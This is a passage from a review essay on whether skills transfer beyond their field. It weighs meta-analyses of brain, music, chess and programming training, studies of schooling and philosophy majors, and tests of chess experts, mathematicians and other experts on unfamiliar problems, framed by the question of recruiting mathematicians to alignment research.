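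The correction for publication bias also involves some judgement. The main method checks whether small trials report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small trials with unimpressive results had gone unpublished, and then estimates the effect in a perfectly precise trial. When this estimate was not reliably above zero, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever of several figures was closest to zero. This rule favours their conclusion and makes the programmes look more alike, but it sometimes raised an estimate. For action video games with active controls, it replaced the main method's implausible −0.43 with −0.01. The correction makes little difference to the conclusion, because even without it the average with active control groups alone is 0.04, again with no true variance.

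Seven of the ten far-transfer meta-analyses came from Sala, Gobet and their co-workers. The agreement among the ten is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent teams would be, because one questionable decision about which studies to include could affect several of the averages.

### Objections from other researchers

Green and colleagues (2019), a group of 48 cognitive training researchers, reject a single average for the whole field. By Gobet and Sala's account, the group argues that every programme is different and will have its own pattern of effects, so "brain training" is too broad a category to study. The group adds that inconsistent methods make it hard to compare results at all, and calls for better standards and more funding. Gobet and Sala agree with many of the proposed standards, but reply that they tested for differences between programmes and found none.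 This is a good answer for memory training, which has 119 samples, but a weak one for chess, and it does not cover programmes that nobody has tried yet.

Gobet and Sala consider it absurd to suggest that training helps only certain people if the average effect is zero, because some people could then gain only if the training harmed others. This argument holds only if the average is exactly zero. If one person in twenty gained 0.4 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.02, too small for these meta-analyses to distinguish from zero. There is no good evidence that such a group exists. But an average over ordinary schoolchildren is not a sensitive test of claims about a small minority of exceptional people, such as research mathematicians.

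Au and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that it made no meaningful difference whether the control group was active or passive. Gobet and Sala object that this analysis counted some studies more than once, stopped at 2016, and mixed near transfer with far transfer. But they accept that there is no placebo effect in trials of video games. For action games, the average effect was 0.08 with all control groups and 0.10 with active ones, which is consistent with this. For other video games played by adults, however, the average fell from 0.15 to 0.03, although only six samples had active controls. The choice of control group may therefore matter a good deal for memory training and not at all for action video games.

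The dispute over music is about what the control groups did. In 2020, Sala and Gobet published a larger meta-analysis, covering 54 studies of music lessons for children. They reported an average effect of 0.18, which dropped to 0.06 in studies with active control groups. Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, re-examined the data and found that some of these comparisons were unfair. In 18 of them, the control children had practised working with the sounds of speech and both groups then took a test of that skill, so music lessons had to beat direct practice to show any effect.

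Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this kind, then the studies without a baseline test, and finally seven results with an unusually strong influence on the average. This left an effect of 0.23, and neither the type of control group nor random assignment made a significant difference. They cite two other recent meta-analyses of music training, which found effects of 0.26 and 0.28. Bigand and Tillmann concede that such effects are small by the standards of education research, but argue that music lessons are cheap and that children enjoy them.

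Their complaint about the control groups is fair, and Sala and Gobet's conclusion that music has no effect looks too confident. But the 0.23 figure averages trials with active and passive controls, so it still includes any effect of the novelty of music lessons in the trials with passive controls. A non-significant difference between the two kinds of trial does not show that they give the same result. At most, the reanalysis makes music a possible exception. Only 18 of the 134 samples with active controls in the second-order meta-analysis came from studies of music training, so a small benefit from music would not change the results for memory training and video games.

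### Programming

The results for computer programming, which the second-order meta-analysis did not include, are much more favourable. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 105 studies and 539 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.49, with 0.75 for near transfer and a moderate effect for far transfer. An older meta-analysis of lessons in languages such as Logo, BASIC and Pascal found an effect of 0.41. If these figures are right, programming lessons improve children's thinking several times as much as music lessons do.

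In the trials of music and memory training, effects were 0.13 to 0.22 smaller with active control groups than with passive ones. If programming lessons owe a similar amount to novelty and expectation, more than half of their 0.49 average would remain. Chess gives more reason for caution, because its average fell from 0.34 to 0.13 when Sala and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the studies, before active control groups were taken into account. The programming average draws on more than a hundred studies, but its reliability still depends on how well they were designed.

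The transfer also may not be far. Programming uses variables, coordinates, angles and if-then conditions, which also appear in mathematics and in many reasoning tests. A pupil who learns about angles by steering a figure around the screen is learning some geometry, so doing better in geometry afterwards may not be far transfer. This would fit the result for Anderson's students, who read faster about a second programming language only where it shared concepts with the first.

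Programming is the best candidate for far transfer among the activities researchers have tested. A convincing trial would give the comparison pupils an equally new and demanding course, perhaps in mathematics, and test both groups on problems with no obvious connection to code. If the programmers still came out ahead by 0.3 or more, the claim that skills never generalise would be wrong.

### Short courses and long careers

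Sala and colleagues call the lack of far transfer "an invariant of human cognition", but acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their findings apply only to the people and programmes in the studies. The participants were mostly beginners, many of them children, and they trained for weeks or months.

The trials provide no evidence either way on whether a tiny benefit could grow large over decades of practice. The English pupils had 30 hours of chess. A mathematician who does 1,500 hours of mathematics a year for twenty years spends 30,000 hours on it, a thousand times as much. A benefit of 0.001 standard deviations after 30 hours would be far too small for any trial to detect, but if it grew in proportion to the hours, it would be a full standard deviation after 30,000. Such growth is unlikely, because learning usually slows down and, if the chunking theory is right, the later years make a skill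 more specialised.

The outcomes also differed. Sala and colleagues used only tests taken immediately after the training, of things such as memory, reasoning and school subjects. These tests can't show whether training helps people learn a new field faster over the following year, which is what Bransford and Schwartz thought researchers should measure. The tests also don't resemble the work of a mathematician who joins an alignment team and has to decide what the problem is before trying to solve it.

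## Studies of schooling: does mathematics or philosophy change how people reason?

A degree takes years, so it resembles an expert's training more closely than a few weeks of chess lessons do. But students choose their own subjects, so studies of schooling need a way to separate the effect of the teaching from differences that already existed between the students.

One way is to compare gains, as researchers do in training trials. Thorndike did this in 1924, in another test of formal discipline. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) reports that he measured how a year of various combinations of subjects affected high-school pupils' performance on an intelligence test. French, chemistry and trigonometry were associated with small improvements, and arithmetic, geometry and algebra with improvements barely above zero. His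 findings hastened the removal of Latin and Greek from school curricula, according to Time's *Big Chief's GG*.

Comparing gains accounts for differences in pupils' starting scores, but not for the possibility that abler pupils also improve faster. That bias should inflate the apparent benefit of subjects that abler pupils choose, so the tiny figures for algebra and geometry are evidence against formal discipline. But an intelligence test is a broad measure, so a subject could improve one kind of reasoning a good deal and barely change the total score.

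### Graduate students in four fields

Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested different kinds of reasoning separately. They gave similar tests to graduate students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the University of Michigan at the start of their first year and again at the start of their third.

Some questions were about statistics. One asked why the leading batter typically has an average of about .450 two weeks into the baseball season, yet nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. The answer is that a high average over a few games may be luck. Other questions were about method. In one, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12 percent under his police chief, and the student has to choose the evidence that would most weaken the claim. The correct choice is that crime fell by 18 percent in two similar cities nearby.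 A third set concerned conditional statements, of the form "if *p* then *q*". An airport official must check that every passenger entering the country has had a cholera inoculation, and each passenger's form shows travel status on one side and inoculations on the other. The official needs to turn over only the forms marked "entering" and those that list no cholera inoculation. Verbal questions like those in admissions tests served as a control.

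The table shows the gains of the students the researchers followed for two years. Each figure is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, calculated from the test statistics in the paper. The effect sizes in earlier sections use a different unit. If gains follow a bell curve, 1.10 means about 86 percent of the students improved, and 0.33 means about 63 percent did.

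| Field | Students | Statistics and method | Conditional statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not reliable) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Verbal scores rose slightly in every field, by 4 to 14 percent, with no reliable difference between fields. Different starting levels can't explain the pattern, because the students in the table began at about the same level in statistics, method and conditional reasoning in every field. Familiarity with the test can't explain it either, because 129 other medical students took the test twice within six weeks and did no better on these questions the second time.

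Lehman and colleagues attribute the results to the rules that students practise in each field. Psychologists learn to ask for control groups. Medical students learn that a test can give a false alarm, and that it is easy to blame the wrong habit for an illness because smokers also tend to drink coffee. Lawyers practise reasoning about permissions and obligations, which have the same form as the cholera rule. Chemists deal mainly with causes that always produce their effects, and the first two years of their programme included no statistics.

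The evidence about chemistry is thin, because nearly half of the Michigan chemists had dropped out. A partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, where fewer dropped out, also found no reliable difference between first-year and third-year chemists. In the social branches of psychology, third-year students answered 64.2 percent of the questions on statistics and method correctly, compared with 40.5 percent for first-year students. Students in branches such as physiological psychology showed no improvement. But Lehman and colleagues separated the two kinds of psychology student only after noticing that the overall effect was smaller than at Michigan, and each of these groups had between 8 and 17 people.

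The evidence is also weaker for conditional statements than for statistics. At Michigan, students' improvement on conditional statements did not differ reliably between fields, so the difference between law and chemistry could be due to chance.

### Teaching one rule

Students who choose psychology may be more ready to learn statistical thinking than students who choose chemistry. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, avoided this problem by assigning people to training at random. They taught the law of large numbers, which says that a larger random sample tends to be more like the whole population. Some of the 347 participants read about the rule and watched an experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from an urn. Others studied three worked examples, and others had both kinds of training, which took about 25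 minutes. Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems, such as whether to trust one's own brief visit to a college or the long experience of several friends.

| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| One-sentence reminder of the rule | 44% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% |
| Three worked examples | 54% |
| Both | 64% |

The statistical answers also got better. The reminder had almost no effect, which suggests that the other groups had learned something and weren't just trying to please the experimenter. The worked examples all dealt with things people can measure objectively, but they helped just as much with matters of taste, such as which college a student would like.

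These participants took the test straight after the lesson, with the rule fresh in their minds. In another experiment, Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, saying the call was a survey of opinions about sport. They randomly assigned each man to be called in either the first or the last week of the course. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The share who gave a statistical answer, such as that an exceptional season is partly luck, rose from 16 percent in the first week to 37 percent in the last. On the question about the .450 batting average, it rose from 50 to 70 percent. Answers to two other questions did not improve, and the researchers could not explain why.

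All the men had chosen statistics, so the choice of subject can't account for the difference between the first week and the last. But some weaker students may have left the course in between, and everyone had also taken other courses that term. Still, the randomized experiment also found a benefit, and together the two studies are good evidence that people can apply a statistical rule learned in a classroom to a conversation about baseball. Even after a whole course, though, 63 percent missed the point about the rookies. Fong and colleagues also deliberately left out problems that almost nobody solves without training, so their lessons may have strengthened an idea that people already had, and might do less for an unfamiliar one.

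### Mathematics and "if" statements

For mathematics itself the best evidence comes from Attridge and Inglis, who followed pupils at five English schools through their first year of A-levels, the optional courses that pupils begin at about 16. They recruited 77 pupils who were taking mathematics and 47 who were taking English literature without mathematics. At the beginning and end of the year, the pupils judged 32 inferences from statements such as "If the card has a T, it also has a 7." There were four kinds of inference. The last column of the table gives the change in how often the mathematics pupils accepted each, in standard deviations:

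| What is known about the card | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a T | It has a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
| It has no T | It has no 7 | No | −0.61 |
| It has a 7 | It has a T | No | −0.47 |
| It has no 7 | It has no T | Yes | −0.45 |

The mathematics pupils got better at three of the inferences and worse at the fourth, which concludes that a card has no T because it has no 7. That inference is valid, since a T would have required a 7. All four changes were statistically reliable, and the literature pupils showed no reliable change on any of the inferences. Judged by formal logic, the mathematics pupils' overall score rose by 0.49 standard deviations. But their answers moved further, by 0.88 standard deviations, towards a narrower reading in which the statement applies only to cards with a T.

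Nobody had taught the pupils logic, and Attridge and Inglis found only one explicit "if … then" in 929 questions from first-year A-level examinations. They suggest that the habit came from solving equations, where a pupil assumes one line and works out what follows from it, always reasoning forwards. Reasoning backwards from a false consequence becomes routine only with proofs by contradiction, which these pupils had not reached.

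The change doesn't seem to come from a rise in general mental ability. Both groups improved slightly on a test of reasoning with abstract patterns and on trick questions where the quick answer is wrong, but the mathematics pupils did not improve reliably more than the others on either. They had started the year ahead on both tests but level with the others on the inferences. Attridge and Inglis adjusted statistically for the head start on the two tests.

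A weakness is that 33 of the mathematics pupils and 9 of the literature pupils missed the second round, although they had scored much like the rest on the first. Attridge and Inglis also warn that the lessons may have this effect only on pupils who have chosen mathematics. They cite an earlier study by Inglis and Simpson in which mathematics undergraduates followed formal logic more closely than equally intelligent students of other subjects, but their reasoning did not change during their first year at university. If the school result is right, some of the effect of mathematics on this kind of reasoning happens early, so one year's gain can't be extrapolated over a mathematician's career.

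### What a year of schooling adds

The effect of schooling as a whole is easier to establish than the effect of a single subject, because governments sometimes change the length of schooling in ways that resemble an experiment. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different districts at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes a study that used this essentially random timing to compare over 100,000 men who later took an intelligence test for military service. Each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points.

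In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined 142 such estimates covering more than 600,000 people. As *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* sums up their result, a year of education adds roughly one to five points, depending on the research design. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the separate figures:

- **5.23 points for starting school a year earlier.** These studies compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but have had different amounts of schooling.
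- **2.06 points for an additional year of basic education.** Reforms like Norway's provide this comparison.
- **1.20 points for an additional year of higher education.** Here researchers compare people who differ in education, and adjust for their scores on an earlier test.

The last design is the weakest because it adjusts for a single early test score, which is partly luck. Of two people with the same early score, the one who goes on to university is more likely to have scored below their ability, and would tend to do better on a later test without learning anything. The adjusted estimate wrongly includes that improvement as an effect of university. Correcting for this shrinks the estimate, which was already the smallest of the three.

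Ritchie and colleagues tested whether gains like these reflect higher general mental ability or only particular skills. They studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in 1947 at age 11, and who took ten more tests at about 70. If schooling raises general ability, people with more schooling should do better on all ten tests, especially those that depend most on general ability, whereas teaching particular skills could raise some scores more than others. After adjustment for scores at age 11, a model in which education had only particular benefits fitted the data better than one in which it worked through general ability or one that combined the two. More education was associated with higher scores on seven tests, especially memory for a story. It made no detectable difference to the other three, which all involve holding a sequence in mind for a few seconds.

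This is consistent with the IQ gains, because an IQ score combines performance on many tasks. If a year of school adds three points to each of seven parts of a ten-part test and nothing to the other three, the average rises by 2.1 points even though no general ability has improved. According to *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, schooling may help even with tests of memory and reasoning by teaching better strategies and test-taking skills.

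The Scottish result is not decisive. In one of Ritchie and colleagues' checks, the particular-skills model's advantage over the mixture nearly disappeared. A benefit on seven of ten tests is also much broader than any found in the trials of memory training. But children spend thousands of hours at school reading, writing and calculating, and many tests require those skills directly.

### Philosophy students

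Philosophy is an obvious candidate for a subject that teaches general reasoning. Philosophy students in the United States have done very well on admissions tests for decades, but a 2024 review by Prinzing and Vazquez, *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, found no good evidence that philosophy was the cause. Their 2025 paper, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, concluded that it does improve thinking, based on the records of 649,511 American undergraduates, of whom 4,843 majored in philosophy.

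The philosophy students did start with an advantage. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57 percent higher odds of choosing philosophy, while mathematics scores made no difference. First-year students who rated themselves as more curious and intellectually rigorous were also more likely to choose it.

To estimate the gain during study, Prinzing and Vazquez compared graduating students after adjusting for these starting scores:

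| Measure at graduation | Philosophy | Other subjects | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal part of the GRE (for graduate school) | 573 | 540 | 0.48 |
| LSAT (for law school) | 157 | 155 | 0.35 |
| Quantitative part of the GRE | – | – | Not reliable |
| Self-rated habits of mind | – | – | 0.24 |
| Self-rated openness to other views | – | – | 0.21 |

Philosophy ranked first of 57 subjects on the verbal GRE and the LSAT, and 30th on the quantitative GRE. The 33-point gap equals 0.48 standard deviations only if the standard deviation is about 69 points, which is low for a test scored up to 800. The calculation probably uses the spread that remains after adjusting for SAT scores, which makes the gap look larger than it would on the usual scale.

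Luck in the SAT scores is unlikely to explain the gap. The 57 percent figure implies that philosophy students began about half a standard deviation ahead on the verbal SAT. If a tenth of the variation in SAT scores is luck, adjusting for those scores would leave only about a tenth of that lead uncorrected. Abilities that the SAT doesn't measure are a bigger problem, as Prinzing and Vazquez accept. The LSAT is mostly a test of logic, and the SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so students who were already good at logic could have chosen philosophy and kept an advantage that the adjustment didn't remove. Only a minority of students take the GRE or LSAT, but the researchers found no sign that the test-takers were a more select group in philosophy than in other majors, judging by their SAT scores.

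Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) disclose in a popular article with the same title that the American Philosophical Association funded the research, which appeared in the association's journal. A real gain in handling arguments seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain, and it does not extend to mathematics.

### Which lessons carry over

The statistics lessons worked and ordinary schooling helps, but people don't always use a rule they have been taught. Cheng and colleagues taught students formal logic for 40 hours, including all four inferences in the card example, and found no reliable improvement on problems like the airport one. Brief instruction about obligations did help, as Lehman and colleagues report. The same researchers found that about 60 percent of people could solve an abstract problem about needing permission for an action, compared with 20 percent for the equivalent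 problem about letters and numbers. People seem to use a rule more readily if it extends something they already half understand from daily life. Another explanation, from Attridge and Inglis, is that such problems may not measure conditional reasoning well.

Lehman and colleagues suggested that the formal rules of mathematics and logic may play little part in everyday reasoning even when they are taught well, but they had not tested any mathematicians. A later study by Lehman and Nisbett found that natural-science undergraduates who took more mathematics courses improved more on conditional problems. The A-level pupils also changed their reasoning, without learning any explicit rule. So practice in mathematics can have some effect on reasoning outside it, but the effect matches what the students practised, including the A-level pupils' rejection of the backward inference.

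Education seems to teach rules and habits that apply in many places, much more than it sharpens the mind in general. Explicit teaching of these rules helps, and so does frequent practice in applying them to ordinary events. A mathematician who has analysed medical trials has had far more practice in thinking about chance and misleading comparisons than one who has worked only on prime numbers.

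## Chess players and mathematicians tested outside their field

Experts have already put in the thousands of hours of practice that a training experiment can't provide. Researchers can give chess masters an unfamiliar puzzle and see whether they do better than people who don't play chess. But nobody assigned the masters to chess at random, so such studies are better evidence about whether chess skill predicts other skills than about whether learning chess improves them.

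### Chess skill and ability tests

In 2007, the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two co-authors wrote that IQ and expert performance are unrelated in fields such as chess, music, sports and medicine. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) tested the claim for chess by combining 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Stronger players tended to score higher on tests of short-term memory, mental speed, acquired knowledge and the ability to solve new problems. The average correlation was 0.24.

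Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2018) published a correction because they had misapplied a formula for handling several results from the same people. The average correlation fell to 0.22. The correlations with memory and with solving new problems remained statistically significant, but those with mental speed and acquired knowledge did not.

A correlation of 0.22 is real but weak. If both measures follow bell curves and we pick two players at random, the one with the higher ability score will be the better chess player about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the original analysis, chess skill correlated more strongly with numerical ability (0.35) than with verbal ability (0.19) or visuospatial ability (0.13), although many people think of chess as a spatial game.

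The correlation with solving new problems also depended on who took part:

| Players | Correlation with solving new problems |
|---|---|
| Young players (average age under 18) | 0.32 |
| Adults | 0.11 |
| Players without an official ranking | 0.32 |
| Ranked players | 0.14 |

Ericsson had predicted something like this. He thought ability helps beginners, but experts acquire specialised skills that make it unnecessary. Masters' use of chunks stored in memory is one such skill. The table fits his view but supports it only weakly, because the adults in these studies were all ranked and most of the young players were not. Researchers also measured skill differently, using tournament ratings for the ranked players but nearly always a chess test for the unranked ones. Such a test may resemble an intelligence test more closely than a tournament does.

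Range restriction explains part of the difference. The ranked players' ratings had a standard deviation of 148 points, compared with 200 for the rating system as a whole. The usual correction for this raises their correlation from 0.14 to about 0.19, still well below 0.32.

The adult correlation of 0.11 is the relevant one for a recruiter. At that correlation, a difference of 400 rating points would go with a difference of only four or five IQ points, yet the higher-rated player can expect to score about 91 percent against the weaker one. A grandmaster title is therefore very good evidence of chess skill, but we would guess only slightly better reasoning ability for a grandmaster than for a serious club player.

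Whether someone plays chess at all is a better predictor of intelligence than how well they play. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) combined seven studies that compared players with non-players, 485 people in all. The players scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on tests related to intelligence, so the average player scored higher than about 69% of non-players. Excluding one study that had not matched the groups on education reduced the difference to 0.38.

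The comparison was meant to test another of Ericsson's arguments, that scientists may score well on intelligence tests only because universities use similar tests in admissions. Chess clubs have no entrance exam, so admission tests can't explain the players' advantage. People of higher ability may still be more likely to choose chess, as Sala and Gobet believe. The poor results of chess lessons make this more plausible than the idea that chess raised the players' scores.

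The size of the advantage is uncertain. The seven studies used tests as different as pattern puzzles, a test of attention and a sorting task, and their results varied more than chance would explain. Sala and colleagues estimate that the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about one standard deviation, depending on the test and the people. One study matched its players and non-players on general intelligence, which probably lowered the average advantage.

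### Planning puzzles

Chess players spend much of a game working out what will happen several moves ahead, so they should do well at puzzles that require planning. One such puzzle is the Tower of London task, in which a person rearranges three coloured balls on three pegs of different heights to match a target. Only one ball can move at a time, a ball with another on top can't move, and shorter pegs hold fewer balls. The problem is well-defined, and the experimenter knows the minimum number of moves needed to solve it.

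Josef Unterrainer and co-workers gave this task to 25 chess players and 25 non-players in *Planning abilities and chess* (2006). The players, who ranged from modest amateurs to experts, solved more problems than the non-players, especially difficult ones. But the two groups did not differ on tests of working memory or of solving new problems, so general mental ability, at least as these tests measured it, doesn't explain the result well.

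The players also took longer. On the hardest problems, they thought for nearly a minute and a half before touching a ball, about twice as long as the non-players, according to Ben (2024) in *Science of Chess*, a newsletter about research on the game. On problems they eventually got wrong, they tended to pause for a long time before their second move, as if they had just noticed a mistake, while the non-players carried on. These pauses varied a great deal between players. The players may have been better at checking their own work, or just more determined to solve the puzzle.

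Unterrainer, Kaller and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison in *Revising Superior Planning Performance in Chess Players*, with a limit on thinking time and 30 people in each group, matched on age, education and general intelligence. The chess players' advantage disappeared, as Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025) note in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*.

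The simplest explanation is that the players did better because they took more time. If chess had made them more efficient planners, they should have solved more problems within the time limit. But the second study had only 30 people per group, so an observed difference of less than about half a standard deviation would not have been statistically significant, and a modest advantage could have gone undetected. Willingness to keep checking a plan when others would have begun to act may also be valuable in itself, whether or not it comes from playing chess. Few research problems have a time limit of a minute or two.

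Campitelli and colleagues tested 25 much stronger players from Argentina, who had an average rating of 2405 and included seven grandmasters. The comparison group was 25 psychology students in Buenos Aires. Everyone was given five Tower of London problems and three questions from the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. One question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but many people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

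| Task | Chess players | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of London problems solved | 97.6% | 72.0% |
| Cognitive reflection questions answered correctly | 69.4% | 25.2% |
| Choices of a larger payment later over a smaller one now | 49.3% | 23.8% |

Both differences in problem solving are at least one standard deviation, and at least twice the average in the seven-study comparison. Campitelli and colleagues expected large differences because they chose tasks that share mental steps with chess. A player must look ahead and resist the first good-looking move long enough to search for a better one. They argue that most earlier studies found only small or moderate differences because ordinary intelligence tests have less in common with chess, an argument that applies Thorndike's theory of identical elements to experts.

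But selection could produce the same results. People who like to look ahead and distrust their first answer may be more likely to enjoy chess and persist with it for years. The study had no intelligence test, so it can't show how much of the advantage would remain among equally able people. The bat-and-ball questions require some arithmetic, and numerical ability is the ability most closely associated with chess skill. Motivation may also have differed, since the players received about $12 and the students received course credit. These data don't independently confirm the seven-study comparison, because it already included the planning and cognitive reflection results.

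Campitelli and colleagues also asked people to choose between certain and uncertain sums of money, such as $100 for sure or a 25 percent chance of $200, which is worth $50 on average. The researchers expected chess players to follow such averages more closely than the students did. The players followed them slightly more closely, but the evidence for a difference was very weak.

### Games against other people

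Strong chess players often reason backwards from where a line of play would end. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a strict version of this called backward induction. A player works out the best choice at the last move, uses it to find the best choice at the move before, and so on back to the start.

The centipede game is a standard example. Two players, Anna and Ben, take turns, and at each turn a player may stop the game or let it continue. With invented payoffs in dollars, a short version looks like this:

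| How the game ends | Anna receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anna stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Anna stops at move 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben stops at move 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 7 | 6 |

At move 4, Ben does better by stopping and getting $8 instead of $6. Anna can foresee this at move 3, so she stops there and takes $5 rather than $3. Ben can foresee that at move 2, so he stops and takes $4 rather than $2. Anna should therefore stop at move 1 and take $2, although both would get more money if they reached move 3.

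The argument depends on what each player believes about the other. Suppose that Anna plans to continue at move 1 and stop at move 3 if she gets the chance. If *p* is the probability that Ben lets the game continue at move 2, her average payoff is

1 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p* = 1 + 4*p*

This is more than $2 whenever *p* is above one quarter. If Anna thinks there is a one in three chance that Ben will continue, she should continue, however well she understands backward induction. A grandmaster who stopped at once would show that they could follow the argument and that they expected their opponent to follow it. A grandmaster who continued might understand the argument just as well but not expect the opponent to follow it. In chess, by contrast, a forced win works whatever the opponent thinks.

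The same difficulty arises in a number-guessing game called the beauty contest. In the usual version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone else works that out, the best guess is 22, and after another step it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero, but a person who picks zero will usually lose if the others stopped after one or two steps.

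Bühren and Frank (2012), in *Chess Players Performance Beyond 64 Squares*, ran a guessing game with more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to some of the best in the world. The grandmasters' guesses were much like other people's. Bühren and Frank conclude that chess players are not especially rational in the game-theoretic sense, and that their skills are rather specific to chess.

A grandmaster playing against amateurs would be right not to choose zero, so similar choices alone would not show that grandmasters reasoned no further than anyone else. Bühren and Frank also looked at players who competed only against others of about their own strength, and the grandmasters still behaved much like everyone else, despite decades of practice at looking ahead on the board. This is stronger evidence, because grandmasters who reasoned further and expected their opponents to do the same should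 have chosen numbers closer to zero. They may still have doubted one another, since a strong chess player won't necessarily think hard about a guessing game.

### Mathematicians and conditional rules

A natural test for mathematicians is a logic problem with no mathematical content, such as the selection task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. A person is shown four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show T, K, 7 and 4. The person has to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if a card has a T, it also has a 7".

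The T card needs checking because a number other than 7 on the back would break the rule. The 4 needs checking because there might be a T on the back. The 7 doesn't need checking, though it's a tempting choice, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 7. The K is irrelevant. The airport official's problem had the same form, but only about 20 percent of people solve the version with letters and numbers.

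In the A-level study by Attridge and Inglis, pupils who had studied mathematics for a year were less likely to make the mistaken inference that makes the 7 card look useful, but also less likely to make the valid one that is the reason for turning over the 4. If people use the same reasoning in the selection task, these pupils should tend to check the T and correctly leave the 7, but overlook the 4. Whatever advantage mathematicians have on such problems probably begins, at least in part, before university, since the undergraduates studied by Inglis and Simpson were ahead of equally intelligent students but did not improve in their first year.

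An expert from another intellectual field will probably do somewhat better than an average person on a new but well-defined problem. The chess studies suggest that the advantage will be largest when the problem resembles the expert's usual work and leaves time to check each step. But clear rules alone do not guarantee an advantage. The rule for winning the guessing game fits in one sentence, yet grandmasters had no visible advantage because choosing well meant judging how far other people would reason.

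## Experts on problems without an agreed answer

Most conceptual alignment research deals with ill-defined problems, meaning that there is no agreed rule for judging how well someone has done. Raising a country's farm output and interpreting a past president's speeches are also ill-defined problems, unlike the puzzles and games that researchers gave chess players. Studies of experts who tackle such problems outside their own specialty therefore come closest to the situation of a mathematician working on alignment.

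### Recording experts as they think

Researchers study how people approach problems without an agreed answer, usually by having them think aloud, because they can't simply mark people right or wrong. Schraagen (1990), in *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, told participants to keep talking from start to finish as if to themselves, without planning what to say. Researchers transcribe the recording, divide the transcript into remarks that each express one idea, and sort the remarks into categories such as understanding the problem or checking a plan.

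Sorting the remarks takes judgement. In *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, Wineburg (1998) had a second person sort them without knowing who had made them. The two sortings agreed at 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Schraagen relied on key words and had no second person sort the remarks. Either way, the method misses any step that an expert takes too quickly to mention.

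The samples are also very small. Wineburg studied two historians, and Schraagen studied 19 people, seven of them experts. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, tested ten professors and 30 undergraduates. In a group of three or four, one unusual person can change the average a great deal, so finding no difference between two such groups is weak evidence that they are alike.

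### Raising Soviet farm output

In 1983, the psychologist James Voss and two co-workers asked people to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture. Crop productivity had been low for several years, and they had to say how they would raise it. Schunn and Anderson summarise how the four groups responded:

| Group | Time spent framing the problem | Solutions | Supporting arguments |
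|---|---|---|---|
| Political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union | A great deal | Few and abstract | Long chains |
| Political scientists who specialised elsewhere, such as in Latin America | A great deal | Few and abstract | Short |
| Chemistry professors | Little | Many and concrete | Short |
| Students taking a course on Soviet domestic policy | Little | Many and concrete | Short |

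Framing the problem means working out its causes before proposing solutions. In a hypothetical case of low farm output, someone who skips this step might suggest more tractors, then better fertiliser, then new seed. Someone who frames the problem might instead decide that farmers have little reason to produce more, and look for a policy that gives them one.

The political scientists from other areas framed the problem much as the Soviet specialists did, so this habit carried over across regions. The chemists were also professional researchers, but they approached the problem no differently from the undergraduates. Dinsmore et al., writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, contrast two views of experts working outside their specialty. They may be "intelligent novices" who draw on general knowledge of how to solve problems, or they may lose their advantage, as Voss argued in 1987.

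The chemists' result is discouraging for a mathematician who wants to work on alignment, but it is ambiguous. The students were taking a course on Soviet policy and probably knew more about it than the chemists did, so the chemists may have needed some general ability just to match them. Schunn and Anderson also point out that the chemists may have had the right skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. Someone who doesn't know how Soviet farms were run would struggle to ask why they produced so little. If the chemists lacked only knowledge, a few months of reading might have changed the result, and Bransford and Schwartz would call the original test unfair for not allowing it.

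Another weakness of the study is that nobody tested the four groups' proposals. It shows who reasoned like a political scientist, but we can't tell from it whose plan would have produced the most wheat.

### Designing experiments in an unfamiliar area

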